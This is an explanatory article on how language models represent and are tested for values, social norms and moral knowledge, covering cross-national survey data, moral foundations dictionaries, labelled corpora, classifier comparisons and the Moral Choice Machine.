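# Values and social norms as knowledge in language models

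## What values, norms and moral knowledge mean in language technology

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants, translation tools and content filters run on such models, and much of the text they handle is material that people judge, such as requests for advice, insults, jokes and accounts of family quarrels. To handle it well, a system needs some record of what people value and which behaviour they find acceptable, much of which differs from one society to the next.

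For Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), Evans, Lesage and colleagues asked adults in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviours is morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. In Indonesia, for example, 89% called gambling morally unacceptable. In Australia, 33% called it unacceptable, 25% acceptable and 43% not a moral issue.

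What would a model have to know here? At the least, that the two publics differ, and roughly by how much. It would also need some way to represent the commonest Australian answer, which declines to treat betting as a moral matter; a system whose only outputs are "wrong" and "fine" has no room for that. Nor can a model get by with a general idea of which countries are strict. Only 5% of Swedes object to abortion, the lowest share anywhere in the survey, yet 59% of them object to marijuana, more than in Argentina or South Africa. Americans condemn extramarital affairs more widely than Kenyans do (90% against 70%) and are among the most relaxed about gambling. How much countries differ also depends on the behaviour, as the extremes in the figures from Pew Research Center show:

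| Behaviour | Lowest share calling it unacceptable | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | France, 53% | Indonesia and Turkey, 92% |
| Using marijuana | Canada, 19% | Indonesia, 91% |
| Gambling | Canada, 27% | Indonesia, 89% |
| Viewing pornography (not asked in India) | Japan, 20% | Indonesia and Nigeria, 85% |
| Having an abortion | Sweden, 5% | Indonesia, 93% |
| Homosexuality | Germany and Sweden, 5% | Nigeria, 96% |
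| Drinking alcohol | Australia and Sweden, 7% | Indonesia, 83% |
| Getting a divorce | Sweden, 4% | India, 65% |
| Using contraceptives | Sweden, 1% | India, 48% |

National figures also don't show differences within a country. Greek men are twice as likely as Greek women to call homosexuality unacceptable (40% against 20%), and in Mexico 70% of adults without a secondary education object to marijuana, against 39% of those with one. Opinions also change over time. The share of Kenyans who said divorce was wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while the share of Indians who said so rose from 53% to 65%. A model that reports that most Kenyans disapprove of divorce would have been right in 2013 but is wrong now.

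### Values, norms and morality

Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, surveyed 127 publications on culture in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They define values as beliefs about desirable ends or ways of behaving, which people rank by importance and use to evaluate things. They treat norms and morals together, as the rules or principles that govern people's behaviour and everyday reasoning, and give the example of the attitude that children owe their parents obedience. They add that a value need not involve an ethical judgement, so a standard of beauty counts as a value.

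The definition of values goes back to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* distinguishes them from norms in two ways. Values are abstract goals that hold across situations, whereas a norm usually refers to a specific action. Each person also ranks their values by priority. For example, "security matters more to me than excitement" expresses a value. A social norm is a shared, mostly unwritten rule about which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation, such as "don't bet with money you owe your brother". Someone who ranks security high has a reason to follow this rule, but no one could derive the rule from the ranking, and two societies with similar priorities may have quite different rules.

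In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) distinguish between descriptive and normative uses of the word "morality". Descriptively, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts. Normatively, morality is the set of principles that govern human conduct, and people who use the word this way are judging actions as right or wrong.

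Liu and colleagues do not sharply separate moral rules from etiquette, and people differ on where that line falls. Adults in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, which supply most research data, are the most likely to distinguish violations that harm someone from violations of convention. A scheme that sorted rules into "moral" and "conventional" in advance would therefore build one group's distinction into the test.

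### Descriptive and normative claims

Vida and colleagues separate descriptive ethics, the empirical study of the norms and values people actually have, from normative ethics, the study of which norms are justified. "Most Indonesian adults consider gambling wrong" is a descriptive claim that a survey can confirm or refute. "Gambling is wrong" is a normative claim, which has to be defended with reasons rather than survey results. To defend such a claim, consequentialists appeal to the outcomes of an action, deontologists to duties and rules, and virtue ethicists to the character of the person acting.

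Philosophers call the gap between descriptive and normative claims the is-ought problem. The fact that many people think something is right does not imply that it is right. This matters in practice for language models because ordinary sentences often leave out whose opinion they express. "Gambling is wrong in Indonesia" could report what Indonesians think or judge people who gamble there. A model that outputs "It's wrong" has produced a normative sentence, even if every label in its training data came from counting opinions.

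Vida and colleagues cite eleven papers in which researchers describe their basis as applied or descriptive ethics but build models that produce moral judgements about situations nobody has rated. The best known of these models is Delphi, whose critics argued that a machine built to issue judgements cannot stay descriptive.

### Knowing a norm, endorsing it, acting on it

The phrase "moral knowledge" has three meanings in this literature. The first is knowledge that a group holds a norm, as when a model is asked how Indonesians see gambling and answers that most disapprove. The second is endorsement of the norm, in the thin sense that the model gives it as its own answer when asked whether gambling is wrong. The third is behavior that follows the norm, such as leaving the poker table out of a plan for an office party in Jakarta.

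These need not go together, and sometimes they should not. A system can report that 96% of Nigerian adults consider homosexuality morally unacceptable without endorsing that view, which is what a journalist or a social scientist would want from it. Endorsement is also the least stable of the three. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) relays a point from Haas and colleagues, who drew up a road map for evaluating models' moral competence: a model can answer from several incompatible normative perspectives, so one answer is weak evidence of any settled standpoint.

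Which of the three a study measures depends on its probe, the test used to extract knowledge from a model. Some probes use the model's answers to questions. Others compare word probabilities, for example whether "wrong" or "fine" is more likely to follow "Gambling is". Still others use embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent words or sentences in the model. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings, so a researcher can measure whether the embedding for "gambling" is closer to the one for "bad" or the one for "good". Probes of probabilities and embeddings measure associations, but whether an association amounts to a report about some group or to a verdict is a matter of interpretation.

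*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tested six models on two tasks: stating which values they prefer in a given cultural and social context, and choosing between actions in that context. The stated values matched the chosen actions poorly, and the size of the mismatch varied with the value, the culture and the topic. One example concerns GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions of health in Nigeria.

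But choosing an action from a list is still a kind of questionnaire. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) moves closer to real use by comparing the values a model states with the dialogue it then writes, over 4,941 scenarios. It found a gap between the two that remained even when the models reasoned explicitly before writing. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue narrowed this gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning did not determine the text.

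In a third test, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) paired a 40-item values questionnaire, built for people, with a large set of scenarios based on Schwartz's ten values. The two sets of results did not match, and the paper concludes that such questionnaires are not enough to characterise the values a model works by. It also cautions that Reddit posts are common in training data, so a model may be recalling a familiar case when it appears to be deciding one.

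In all three studies, a model's answers were a poor guide to its conduct, and Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of tests that question models directly. People also show a gap between values and actions, and the term for it comes from environmental and social psychology. These studies compare a model's stated values with its own actions, so a model could act in perfect accord with those values and still misjudge what people in Nigeria think.

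### The human yardsticks

Researchers need data from people to check whether a model is right about people. Nearly all of this data comes from a handful of theories and surveys, which measure different things.

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out the first version of moral foundations theory in 2004, and Haidt developed it with Jesse Graham. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Haidt later added liberty, and a revised questionnaire from 2023 splits fairness into equality and proportionality. People fill in these questionnaires about themselves, so the scores describe how much weight individuals give to each kind of concern, not whether particular things such as gambling or divorce are wrong. Several studies have pointed out that the structure of the original questionnaire differs between groups, for instance between religious and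 non-religious respondents and across cultures. Large samples, such as the 336,691 people in 67 cultures covered by a 2020 analysis of sex differences, do not remove this problem.

Schwartz's theory concerns values in general, moral or not. He distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement rest on similar motives and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who seeks novelty will find it hard to keep old customs. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. The circle can also be used to predict particular attitudes. Among more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, those who ranked conformity and tradition high were less likely to agree that gay people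 should be free to live as they wish, and those who ranked universalism or hedonism high were more likely to agree. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), Schwartz and his co-authors divided the circle into 19 narrower values and tested this version on 6,059 people from ten countries.

Research in this tradition finds that individuals differ a great deal in their priorities, but the average priorities of most societies follow a similar order. If a model being tested gave that common order for every country, its answers could look well informed even if it had no specific information about any of them.

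Geert Hofstede worked at the level of whole societies. As *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research* recounts, he collected data from over 100,000 people in 50 countries and three regions between 1967 and 1973, while employed as a psychologist at IBM. Later studies added airline pilots, students, civil service managers, "up-market" consumers and elites. None of these groups is a cross-section of a nation. From the answers he derived dimensions on which national cultures differ, four at first and eventually six:

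- power distance, or how far people accept that power is unequal
- individualism against collectivism
- masculinity against femininity
- uncertainty avoidance
- long-term against short-term orientation
- indulgence against restraint

According to Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module*, the questionnaire behind the scores, the results are meaningful only as a comparison between two or more samples that match in everything except culture. Researchers may not use it to score an individual or a single country. The meaning of a score is therefore doubtful when someone gives the questionnaire to one language model and treats the result as the model's "culture". Asking the model to answer as a person from each of several countries is closer to the intended design, but it is far from clear what would count as matched samples.

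Since 1981, the World Values Survey (WVS) has put a standardised questionnaire to representative national samples of the general public in almost 120 societies. It covers topics such as religion, gender equality, politics, work, family and tolerance of foreigners. For the seventh wave (2017–2020), the WVS set an effective sample of 1,200 adults in countries of more than two million people and 1,000 in smaller ones. Samples of that size give a usable national average but less reliable estimates for a region or a religious minority within a country. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026.

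Pew's surveys cover fewer countries but ask about specific behaviours, which brings them closest to norms. Outside the United States, Evans and colleagues used nationally representative samples totalling 28,333 adults. Interviewers reached people mostly by telephone in richer countries and face to face in places such as India, Kenya and Brazil, while Australians answered through a largely online panel. American respondents read "morally wrong" where everyone else heard or read "morally unacceptable", so a gap of two or three points between the United States and another country is weak evidence of a real difference.

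Liu and colleagues name Pew surveys, the World Values Survey and Hofstede's cultural dimensions as the usual standards for checking whose values a model matches. A model can do well on one and badly on another, since a model that agrees with a national average on the importance of family may still differ from it on gambling.

### What researchers have meant by the words

Vida, Simon and Lauscher examined how carefully their own field handled these distinctions. In January 2023 they searched three scholarly databases for terms such as "moral norm", "ethics" and "deontology", took the first hundred results from each, and discarded duplicates and papers on other subjects, such as court rulings or self-driving cars. After adding eight papers from reference lists, they had 92 papers on morality in NLP, the earliest from 2006 and 27 of them from 2022. They coded each paper by hand for its goal,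 theoretical basis, terms and data. To check the coding, they hired two annotators to answer questions about a sample of 25 papers. The annotators' answers agreed well with the coding (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.707, where 1 is complete agreement).

Of the 92 papers, 59 mention moral psychology, and 49 of those are based on moral foundations theory. Only 26 mention an ethical theory such as consequentialism, and 16 of those discuss it in any detail. Ten papers draw on both fields, and 17 mention neither. Most of the papers (61, or 66.3%) do not define the terms they use. Vida and colleagues also found one paper that presents moral foundations theory as an ethical framework. The theory describes how people form moral judgments, but it offers no principle for deciding who is right.

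Where papers do define their terms, the definitions conflict. Morality is described as principles for telling right from wrong, a system of values, a set of behavioural norms, or socially constructed expectations about what is acceptable. Moral values are described as principles, as "abstract motivations" or as something on a higher level than personality traits. To capture morality in tweets, researchers in one study counted the words that matched a dictionary.

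The data are narrower than such broad words suggest. Thirty-two of the papers use Twitter and nine use Reddit. Only 33 state which language they deal with, and 75.8% of those, or 25 papers, deal with English; the other 59 leave the reader to guess. Just four papers cover more than one language. (The shortage of resources for other cultures is a large part of why models know less about them.)

The survey's stated limits are that it covers only papers in English, takes its philosophical definitions from the Western tradition and leaves out the rest of AI research. It also stops in early 2023, before most of the work on chat models.

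Loose terms can mislead readers even when the experiments are sound. Suppose three teams each report that a model captures morality well. One counted moral words in posts, another compared the model's verdicts with those of crowd workers, and the third correlated the model's estimates with a survey across countries. In the post "Lost the rent at the casino again," a word counter may find nothing moral. A verdict model will probably call it bad to gamble away the rent, and most people anywhere might agree. Neither result shows how attitudes to gambling differ between Indonesia and Australia, which is the kind of difference the third team tests. The three scores measure different things, so averaging or ranking them makes no sense, but a reader who sees only the word "morality" in each abstract cannot tell that they differ.

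The output "Gambling is wrong" can count as both a success and a failure, because it matches the majority view in Indonesia but not in Australia. If the benchmark's builders wanted a report of what some group thinks, the output does not answer the question. Readers cannot tell which of these interpretations applies unless the paper specifies whether its labels are descriptive or normative and whose opinions they record.

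More recent work defines its terms more often, but the definitions differ, as they do for "moral competence". In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. They criticise existing tests for giving models scenarios with the moral features already marked and then scoring only the verdict. Their own test scores five abilities, including picking out the morally relevant features of a case and noticing when information is missing. Haas and colleagues, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises them, distinguish competence from moral performance. A model performs well if its outputs are acceptable, but is competent only if it produces them for morally appropriate reasons. Otherwise it may be a facsimile that imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of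 Large Language Models* defines moral competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate moral considerations and produce judgements that fit the context. It warns that current models have no moral competence at all in a stronger sense, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A model that judges every case well but acts against its own judgement would count as competent under this paper's weaker definition, but not under the one Kilov and colleagues give.

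## Moral word lists and texts labelled for moral content

The oldest way to give a program some moral knowledge is to give it a list of words. The list assigns each word to one of the five moral foundations, from care to purity (also called sanctity), and the program scores a text by counting the words for each foundation. Such a list shows that "compassion" belongs to talk about care and "obey" to talk about authority, but it contains no norms. An article on gambling that scores high on purity uses the language of purity, but its author may have been attacking the casinos or mocking the people who attack them.

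Researchers like the method because it needs no training and anyone can see which words produced a score. Vida and colleagues found the first of these lists in 35 of the 92 papers they surveyed. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses words from a later list to score models' one-sentence justifications.

### Who chose the words

Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt made the first Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) for their own research, taking words from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. It has 324 entries, including 168 stems such as "venerat*", which matches both "venerated" and "veneration". Each entry marks a virtue or a vice of some foundation, or morality in general, and all entries have equal weight. They first used it to score church sermons. Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues recount in *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations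 Dictionary* (2019) that liberal preachers used more words for care, fairness and loyalty than conservative ones, and fewer for authority and purity.

Jeremy Frimer and colleagues, including Graham and Haidt, released MFD 2.0 in 2019. They started with typical words for each foundation, found the words closest to these in an embedding, and decided by hand which to keep. The list has 2,104 words, again without weights. Provalis Research, a software company that distributes the list, reports that the team tested it on essays of about 100 words and found a higher average validity than for earlier lists, but the manuscript behind this claim is unpublished.

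Hopp and colleagues based the extended dictionary (eMFD), published in 2021, on the judgements of ordinary readers instead of experts. They recruited 854 people online, gave them news articles with one foundation assigned to each article, and asked them to highlight the passages that expressed it. A word's weight is the share of its appearances that these readers highlighted. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "suffer", which has a care weight of 0.32 because people looking for care highlighted it 32% of the time. The eMFD holds 3,270 words, each with five weights between 0 and 1.

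Araque and colleagues created MoralStrength (2020), which *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes as a semi-automated extension of the first MFD. It has about 1,000 lemmas (dictionary forms of words), each with a number for how strongly it relates to its moral foundation. A user can score a text by averaging the numbers of the listed words it contains.

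These lists overlap surprisingly little. Nguyen and colleagues found only 281 words in both the MFD and MFD 2.0, less than half of the older list, and 89.5% of the eMFD's words appear in neither. The eMFD's highest-weighted words for care include odd entries such as "pocket", "income" and "drivers", presumably because the readers highlighted whole passages and every word in a passage about harm gained some weight.

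### How a text gets its score

With the MFD or MFD 2.0, the score is a simple proportion:

**score for a foundation = words in the text that belong to the foundation ÷ all words in the text**

With the eMFD, the program adds up weights and divides by the number of words it recognised:

**score for a foundation = sum of the matched words' weights for it ÷ number of matched words**

A matched word is any word in the text that the dictionary contains.

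In the sentence "Cruel owners let their dogs suffer," the MFD counts "cruel" and "suffer" as care words. Two of the six words match, so the care score is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and the other four foundations score zero. The eMFD gives "suffer" a care weight of 0.32. If "cruel" had a care weight of 0.40 (an invented figure) and no other word in the sentence were in the dictionary, the care score would be (0.32 + 0.40) ÷ 2, or 0.36. The other foundations usually score above zero too, because each matched word has a weight for all five.

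The two results look alike, but the first formula measures how much of a text consists of care words, while the second measures how strongly the recognised words lean towards care. Adding six words that neither list contains lowers the first score to 0.17 but leaves the second at 0.36.

Neither formula accounts for grammar. "Good owners never let their dogs suffer" contains "suffer", so a program that counts virtues and vices separately will record harm, even though the sentence forbids it. Merging virtue and vice, as many researchers do, avoids this error because the sentence concerns care either way, but the score then no longer shows whether the writer approves.

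Words with double meanings cause bigger problems. *Moral Expressions in 280 Characters or Less*, a study of British politicians' tweets after the Brexit vote, found that the eMFD agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 66% of 300 tweets. The list treats "faith" and "lords" as sanctity words, but when the researchers checked 197 tweets with "lord" and 85 with "faith", none was about religion. The politicians were referring to the House of Lords or to having faith in people. The researchers removed both words and added terms for immigration, Islam and Turkey to the sanctity category, arguing that Brexit debates treated these as matters of purity. These changes probably made the list fit those tweets better but other texts worse.

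A count of moral words also cannot separate what a text asserts from what it reports. One news sentence in the data of Nguyen and colleagues reports a man's view that sexuality should adhere to "its God-given purpose". Any score for sanctity goes to the article, although the reporter may not share the view. This matters a good deal if the aim is to learn what a group of people believes.

Text length and stereotypes also affect the counts. In a 140-word Reddit post about giving up on a sister addicted to meth, MFD 2.0 matched a single authority word, "refuses", and marked the post as concerned with authority. The same list assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care, so a family story can score differently depending on which parent appears in it.

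Such errors change findings. An earlier study of moral dilemmas on Reddit used MFD 2.0 and found every foundation except fairness prominent in posts about family and marriage. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a trained classifier, only loyalty was prominent.

### Texts that people have labelled

The alternative to listing words is to have people label whole texts and train a program on them. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has about 35,000 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet with any number of virtues and vices, or as non-moral. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus has 17,886 comments from 12 forums on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. It splits fairness into equality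 and proportionality, and adds a "thin morality" label for comments that make a moral point without drawing on any foundation. Researchers often add a third corpus, made of sentences from the highlighted news articles used to build the eMFD.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, report how far annotators agreed, using a measure that is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree half the time. On Twitter it runs from 0.52 for authority to 0.71 for care, and on Reddit from 0.64 for fairness to 0.83 for sanctity. For the news articles it never exceeds 0.44 on any foundation. The Reddit figure for sanctity is high partly because only about one comment in ten has that label, and annotators who both leave it off count as agreeing. On whether a text has any moral content, the figures are 0.34 for Twitter and 0.38 for Reddit, which means that two annotators agree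 about two times in three. *Moral Association Graph* found 9,759 tweets that no annotator called non-moral and 2,651 that every annotator did, with annotators split on most of the others.

The usual way to resolve these disagreements is to give a text every foundation that at least one annotator chose. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a tweet warning that a "race war" is being engineered in America. Two annotators labelled it harm and the third labelled it care and fairness, so it counts as both care and fairness. Nguyen and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that people more often overlook a moral concern than imagine one.

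### Classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar texts

Nguyen and colleagues pooled the three corpora, 87,135 texts in all, and held back a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train Mformer, a set of five classifiers, one per foundation, built from the language model RoBERTa. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random text with the foundation higher than a random text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

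| Method | AUC across the five foundations |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity to seed words | 0.51–0.59 |
| MFD | 0.54–0.64 |
| MFD 2.0 | 0.59–0.66 |
| eMFD | 0.59–0.69 |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 0.76–0.81 |
| Mformer | 0.83–0.85 |

The eMFD does this poorly even though the test includes sentences from the articles that supplied its weights. Embedding similarity compares the average embedding of a text with that of a few typical words. Its weak result is more open to dispute, because *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* cites earlier work in which a version that used the whole MFD did better than counting.

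A trained classifier learns the habits of its corpus along with the moral content. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, trained a similar model, DeBERTa, on one platform and tested it on both. The AUC fell for every foundation when the platform changed:

| Foundation | Twitter test, trained on Twitter | Twitter test, trained on Reddit | Reddit test, trained on Reddit | Reddit test, trained on Twitter |
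|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.899 | 0.749 | 0.869 | 0.775 |
| Care | 0.897 | 0.811 | 0.896 | 0.823 |
| Fairness | 0.906 | 0.770 | 0.830 | 0.745 |
| Loyalty | 0.866 | 0.713 | 0.878 | 0.777 |
| Sanctity | 0.875 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.804 |

Performance drops most for loyalty in both directions, perhaps because talk of loyalty depends on which groups a forum's users care about. A change of topic within one platform can cause a similar drop, and Liscio and colleagues (2022) studied this across the seven Twitter topics. Mformer, which was trained on three sources, transfers unevenly. On short descriptions of wrongdoing written by psychologists for experiments, it reached an AUC of 0.95 for authority but only 0.75 for loyalty, and it confused the two when a head cheerleader booed her own school's team. On one collection of one-sentence norms from crowd workers, its AUC was between 0.65 and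 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels. For instance, "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" had no fairness label.

### Language models on the same labels

A chat model can do the task without training if a prompt names the five foundations and asks which ones a text expresses. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* found that this worked badly. Its F1 scores combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases the model finds. For loyalty on Twitter, DeBERTa scored 0.70, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.43 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.28. Claude missed 68% of the tweets labelled for loyalty.

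But DeBERTa had been trained on tweets from the same corpus. The version trained only on Reddit data is a fairer comparison, and its lead over Claude is much smaller. It scored 0.54 on loyalty in tweets, and on fairness Claude was ahead, 0.67 to 0.63. A good part of the tweet-trained model's advantage seems to come from training on tweets from that corpus and their annotators' labels.

A month later, *Beyond Human Judgment*, by the same two researchers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its statistical model estimates how often each annotator misses a foundation or sees one that is absent, and infers the most probable label for each text instead of letting one annotator's vote decide it. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 20% of the loyalty tweets, while the average human annotator missed 47%. Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators.

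Both studies use the same tweets, so the reversal must come largely from how each defines a correct answer. The second standard has its own weakness, because Skorski and Landowska added each language model to the pool of annotators, so its votes helped decide which answers were correct. They also looked at texts where a model had marked far more than the annotators, and an independent expert agreed with the model in most cases. In one of these texts, a commenter asked whether France's president should depose "the Algerian dictator". No annotator saw anything moral in it, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. It is hard to say whether the annotators missed something or Claude read too much into a political question.

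The ranking also depends on the type of text. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) compared their trained classifier, CHARM, with MoVA, a method of prompting language models. CHARM scored higher on news (an AUC of 0.83 against 0.68), and MoVA scored higher on the psychologists' short descriptions (0.96 against 0.89). None of these comparisons includes a leading model of 2026.

### Translating a dictionary

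Matsuo and colleagues made the first Japanese version of the MFD in five steps:

1. A program looked up every English word covered by the stems in the MFD, which gave 891 words.
2. The team removed 58 words that had nothing to do with morality.
3. The program collected all the translations of the rest from an online dictionary, 2,044 Japanese words.
4. It kept those that were most frequent in two large collections of Japanese text.
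5. The team merged related forms, dropped 23 words that did not translate back into English, and reassigned categories by hand.

The final list has 718 terms. The last step is delicate because "protect", "guard", "shelter" and "obey" can all become 守る (*mamoru*), a verb that Japanese speakers use both for protecting a child and for keeping a rule. Three native speakers decided that its core meaning was protection, so the list counts it as a virtue of care. A Japanese sentence that uses the verb for obeying rules therefore scores for care, while its English counterpart would score for authority.

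The Japanese list keeps other choices from the English one unchanged. Like the MFD, it counts "individual" (個人, *kojin*) as a vice against the group. It has 129 terms for the virtues of authority and 42 for those of fairness. Matsuo and colleagues interpret this difference as reflecting the value Japanese culture places on hierarchy and group harmony, but it could equally reflect how many Japanese translations the English words have.

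To validate the list, they asked 386 people to describe situations that upheld or violated each foundation. As expected, the descriptions for each foundation used that foundation's words more often than those of the others. However, the participants had just read short explanations of the foundations and may have borrowed their wording. In a harder test, they checked whether people who score high on a foundation in the moral foundations questionnaire also use more of its words. The correlations were weak for care (0.12) and fairness (0.11) and close to zero for the other three. The total number of words a person wrote correlated at least as strongly with their score on every foundation (0.12 to 0.29), so the dictionary added little to a plain word count.

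Despite this, researchers use the translated lists to compare cultures. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* applies the 324-entry English list and the 718-term Japanese one to tweets in the two languages. A difference in scores could come from the people or from the lists, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone. *How social media expression can reveal personality* uses a simplified Chinese version with 590 words and phrases in the same eleven categories.

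Trained classifiers can avoid translation, with mixed results. On Instagram comments about Brazilian politics, Fu and Rizoiu measured an AUC of 0.62 for Mformer, 0.78 for MoVA and 0.82 for CHARM. Mformer was trained on English, while CHARM's training data included some tweets in Portuguese.

### Whether the five foundations carry over

All these tools assume that the five foundations are the right categories everywhere. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise the theory, the foundations are universal, but what counts as a virtue or a vice within them varies. Researchers found the predicted five factors in answers to the Japanese questionnaire, which is some evidence that the foundations are universal. The validation of the Japanese dictionary cannot add to this evidence, because participants gave examples only under the five given headings, so concerns outside the five could not appear.

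Mohammad Atari and colleagues, including Haidt and Graham, compared 25 populations in seven languages. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes his conclusion that "the nature of morality might vary from one culture to another". The participants were educated enough to complete an online survey, so the study may understate the differences between populations.

A rival theory, morality as cooperation, names seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, loyalty to the group, returning favours, heroism, deference, fair division and respect for property. Family, heroism and property have no foundation of their own among the five. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* describes a crowd-built dictionary for this theory too, and CHARM uses its scores as an extra input. When Fu and Rizoiu removed that input, CHARM's F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments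 and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the psychologists' descriptions. The cooperation scores evidently help a program to find the five foundations in English text. These tests cannot show whether the scores describe moral life in Japan or Brazil any better than the foundations do, because the labels allow only the five foundations.

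## Moral associations that models learn from ordinary text

A model can learn moral associations from text that nobody wrote or labelled for that purpose. In newspapers and novels, "murder" appears near "prison" and "horrible", and "hug" appears near "friend" and "happy". Because a word's embedding depends on the words that appear around it, "murder" ends up closer to "horrible" than to "happy", even if the training data contains no statement that murder is wrong.

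In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues used this fact to build a test, which showed that embeddings contain human stereotypes, for example about women and prestigious jobs. The test takes a word's average similarity to one list of words and subtracts its average similarity to an opposed list. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

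In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) ran the test on about 20,000 verbs, using a list of positive words and a list of negative words. The fifty highest-scoring verbs include "thank" and "hug", but also "brunch" and "sightsee". The fifty lowest include "murder" and "torture", but also "suppurate" and "miscount". These results are unsurprising because the positive list contains "rainbow" and "vacation", and the negative list contains "cancer", "poor" and "divorce". The test measures how pleasant a word's associations are, which only partly overlaps with morality.

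### The Moral Choice Machine

Sophie Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues introduced the Moral Choice Machine in 2019. It scores whole phrases, so "kill time" and "kill people" can come out differently. The original version uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a sentence into 512 numbers and learned to do so from forums, question-and-answer sites, news pages and Wikipedia. The method has four steps:

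1. Put the action into a question, such as "Should I kill people?"
2. Compute the embeddings of the question and of two opposite answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not".
3. Subtract the question's similarity to the second answer from its similarity to the first.
4. Repeat this with nine other questions, such as "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?", and average the results.

For one question, the score is:

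**score = cos(question, affirming answer) − cos(question, denying answer)**

Suppose that "Should I kill people?" has a similarity of 0.62 to the affirming answer and 0.68 to the denying one. Its score is the difference, −0.06. If "Is it okay to kill people?" has similarities of 0.57 and 0.60, its score is −0.03, and the two scores average −0.045. These similarities are invented, but the average is close to the actual score for "kill people" over all ten questions, which was −0.047. "Kill time" scored 0.009, and "greet my friend" scored 0.036, the highest of the phrases tested.

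The ranking is often sensible among phrases that share a verb, but it can be absurd across different verbs. "Eat animal products" scored −0.061, below killing people, and "marry a man" tied with killing people at −0.047. "Eat meat" and "be vegetarian" are both among the 25 most negative phrases, while "torture prisoners" is among the 25 most positive. Schramowski and colleagues accept that comparisons between quite different actions are questionable. They also found that adding positive adjectives can raise the score of a harmful action. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019.

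The main statistical result for the Moral Choice Machine is a correlation of 0.73 between its verb scores and the same verbs' scores in the word test. Both measures come from text, so the correlation does not show that either matches human judgments. It also covers only the fifty highest-scoring and fifty lowest-scoring verbs, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation.

### Retraining on other periods and kinds of text

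If the associations come from the text, different text should produce different scores. To test this, Schramowski and colleagues retrained the encoder on Reuters news from three periods, on digitised books from the British Library, and on a collection that combined four religious works with the constitutions of 193 countries. They then ranked the same actions from most to least positive for each set of texts. The table gives some of the ranks, where 1 is the most positive:

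| Action | News 1987 | News 2008–09 | Religious texts and constitutions | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a good parent | 3 | 9 | 31 | 26 | 75 | 3 |
| Go to church | 94* | 27 | 11 | 110 | 73 | 57 |
| Divorce my wife | 123** | 125 | 96 | 47 | 28 | 123 |
| Have a gun to defend myself | 77* | 97 | 103 | 28 | 30 | 120 |
| Kill people | 107 | 84 | 67 | 75 | 98 | 122 |

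\* The verb and the rest of the phrase never occur close together in these texts. \** The verb itself never occurs.

Some of these rankings are expected. Going to church ranks highest in the religious texts and constitutions, and going to work and to school moved to the top in the news of 2008–09. Other rankings are hard to read as a record of anyone's morals. Killing people ranks higher in the religious texts and constitutions than in any other collection. In books from 1510 to 1699, "torture myself" and "torture my friend" are the second and third most positive actions, and in the eighteenth century "divorce a rich wife" ranks first.

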